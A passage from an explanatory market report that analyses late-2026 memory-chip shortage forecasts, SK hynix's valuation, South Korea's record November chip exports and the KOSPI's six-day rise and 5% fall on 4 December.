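| SK hynix | sales volume across the industry up by a mid-20s percentage for DRAM and a high-teens percentage for NAND | shortage until 2030; DRAM and HBM in effect sold out until the end of 2029 |

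Samsung's forecast for 2028 comes from its earnings call. None of the forecasters in the table expected a surplus in 2027, so they disagreed about how quickly supply would catch up after that.

Goldman Sachs expected prices to fall even though memory would still be slightly scarce. This is less odd than it sounds. In the earlier shortage example, buyers reduced their purchases by 2% when the price rose 10%. A shortage of 5.1% then raises the price about 25% above the level at which supply would meet demand, and a shortage of 1.2% raises it by only 6%. Moving from one to the other lowers the price by about 16%:

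1.06 ÷ 1.255 − 1 ≈ −16%

That is close to the bank's forecast, although the example's figure for buyers' response is only an assumption.

A 20% fall in prices would reduce profit by 25% at a company with fixed costs and an operating margin of 80% (20% ÷ 0.8). SK hynix's quarterly operating profit would drop from its level in the third quarter of 2026 to about 62 trillion won, which is still higher than in the second quarter. Sales of additional chips would offset part of the loss. Goldman Sachs was therefore forecasting an end to the boom's growth rather than a slump like that of 2023.

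Share prices implied something much worse. At 1.03 million won per share, SK hynix was worth roughly 720 trillion won, if the number of its shares had changed little since July. Its third-quarter operating profit, multiplied by four and reduced by about 22% for tax, comes to 260 trillion:

720 ÷ 260 ≈ 2.8

In the earlier valuation example, a multiple of 3 meant one more year of high profits and then a permanent drop of about three-quarters. SK hynix also had 98.7 trillion won in cash, net of debt, so investors were paying even less for its future profits than the multiple suggests. Some of the discount may reflect heavy foreign selling or the higher return that investors want from such a volatile share. But the price is hard to explain unless investors seriously feared falling demand as well as growing supply.

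Such a fear would not require AI spending to collapse. Gartner expected data centers and other enterprise buyers to account for 51.9% of the memory market in 2027. If they bought 10% less than planned, total demand would be about 5.2% lower:

0.519 × 10% ≈ 5.2%

This would be enough to eliminate the 5.1% shortage Goldman Sachs estimated, a year before the bank expected it to ease. The calculation is approximate because Gartner's share covers all memory and is measured in money.

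SK hynix expected the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by more than 60% in 2027, and the electrical capacity they had secured to more than double. A company that has secured power for a data center has good reason to fill it with servers. SK hynix also argued that more factories would not increase supply proportionately, because HBM uses more silicon per gigabyte and each new generation of manufacturing adds less output than the last.

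SK hynix's near-term plans weaken the last argument slightly. The company expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, roughly the growth it forecast for the whole market in all of 2027. It was filling a new factory at the time, so this pace could not continue, but output can jump when new production lines open.

Its plan to install machines only when customers need them is sensible, but can't prevent a surplus on its own, because a maker that waits may lose customers to a rival that expands sooner. Samsung was increasing its spending faster than ever, and CXMT had its own reasons to expand regardless of price.

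The banks' forecast for 2028 seems easier to defend than SK hynix's for 2030. It mainly requires factories that companies have already paid for to open on time. SK hynix's view depends on its forecast that the market for AI data center infrastructure will grow by about 40% a year until 2030, which would make it almost four times as large as in 2026:

1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8

Customers would have to pay for this growth, and the October sell-off largely reflected doubts that they could. A shortage forecast that assumes they will pay is not evidence against those doubts. Both companies also sell memory, so they have an interest in persuading customers to order early.

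Nam Dae-jong, an analyst at Daol Investment & Securities, thought the balance of supply and demand was holding back chip shares more than uncertainty about earnings was. His view fits November well, when even the analysts who cut their targets had little doubt about profits over the next few quarters.

### Record exports and falling shares

On 1 December the trade ministry reported that South Korea had exported $121.6 billion of goods in November, 100.2% more than a year earlier. Chip exports had risen 264.9%, according to Lee. Together with the chips' 51.8% share of the total, these growth rates give the figures for November 2025:

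| $ billion | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 17.3 | 63.0 | +265% |
| Everything else | 43.5 | 58.6 | +35% |
| Total | 60.7 | 121.6 | +100% |

Chips accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. A few days before the ministry published these figures, the chipmakers were worth less than half as much as in June.

A November export figure counts chips that left the country that month, mostly at prices that makers and customers had agreed earlier, while a share price depends on profits for many years to come. In the earlier valuation example, with two boom years left, the first year's profit makes up about 20% of the share's value, so a single month's profit makes up less than 2%. A record month hardly changes the value unless it persuades investors to expect more profit later.

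Most of the growth in chip exports came from higher prices. SK hynix's average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3.5 times its level a year earlier, and South Korea's chip exports in November were worth 3.6 times as much as a year earlier. Goldman Sachs expected memory prices to be 20% lower in 2028 than in 2027. If prices had been 20% lower in November, the same shipments would have earned about $50 billion instead of $63 billion, and total exports would have been about 10% lower.

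The comparison with the previous year also hides how little exports had grown recently. November's total was only 0.2% higher than the previous monthly record, $121.3 billion in September. Exports were very high but roughly flat, at least from September to November. Investors who had bought the shares in June at twice the price were counting on further growth.

The export figures still matter because they show that customers were continuing to accept deliveries and pay high prices six weeks after the crash, which rules out a sudden collapse in orders. The KOSPI rose 1.21% on the day of the announcement.

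### The six-day rise and the fall of 4 December

The KOSPI rose in every session from 26 November to 3 December and gained 17.5%, from 4,697.51 to 5,518.27. It rose partly because investors expected the stabilization fund to start buying and many thought prices had fallen too far.

Foreign investors also returned, buying a net 6.1 trillion won of shares in the four sessions to 2 December, mainly in chip and power equipment companies (Park, 2026, *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs*). They added 740 billion won on 3 December. Their purchases equaled about an eighth of what they had sold between September and late November. Retail investors, who had bought as prices fell in October, sold a net 2.4 trillion won on the last day of the rise.

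News about Nvidia hurt Korean shares again on 2 December, when the KOSPI gave up most of a 3% gain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had acknowledged to American lawmakers that some of the company's AI chips had reached China through indirect channels, and investors were waiting for a public hearing.

On 3 December the rise spread beyond chips. *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026) reported that HD Hyundai Electric, which makes transformers and other power equipment, gained 20.08% after the US House of Representatives passed an economic bill. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities argued that Korean shares still had room to recover, because the KOSPI had fallen by as much as 40% from its peak, Samsung Electronics by 45% and SK hynix by 54%, compared with 34% for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index.

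The Korean figures seem to be for 3 December, after the rebound. At its lowest close, the KOSPI had been 48% below its record, and SK hynix, at 1.03 million won, was about 65% below its June price of 2.919 million won. The gap between Korean and American chip shares had therefore been much wider a week earlier, before the rebound closed a good part of it. Han Ji-young was more cautious, noting that the index had lost some of its gains late in the session two days in a row.

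On Friday 4 December the KOSPI opened 1.83% higher and climbed to 5,682.55, a gain of 2.98%, but by 11:43 a.m. it had fallen below Thursday's close. According to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026), The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was falling short of its internal target for fourth-quarter revenue because its latest GPT model was selling slowly. A sidecar took effect at 2:43 p.m., seven minutes before the daily cutoff for sidecars. The index closed at 5,241.55, down 5.01% on the day and 7.8% below its morning high.

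Samsung Electronics fell 6.07% and SK hynix 6.28%. Across the market, 757 shares fell and 127 rose. Foreign investors sold a net 958 billion won, more than they had bought the day before. Individuals sold 443 billion, while institutions bought 463 billion.

The report was worse news than the October one about OpenAI. The lower revenue figure that alarmed investors in October mostly reflected a different way of counting sales made through partners, but in December OpenAI was behind its own plan. It could have missed an ambitious target and still be growing quickly, but the report added to doubts about whether it could pay its suppliers.

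Seo of Mirae Asset Securities said investors feared that slow growth at OpenAI would affect data center investment and long-term demand for AI, and that many also wanted to take profits after the recent rise. Both probably mattered, because the market had gained 17.5% in six sessions and many recent buyers had profits to take. Even after Friday's fall, the KOSPI was up by more than 6% for the week. It was 5.6% below its close on 15 October and 42% below its record.
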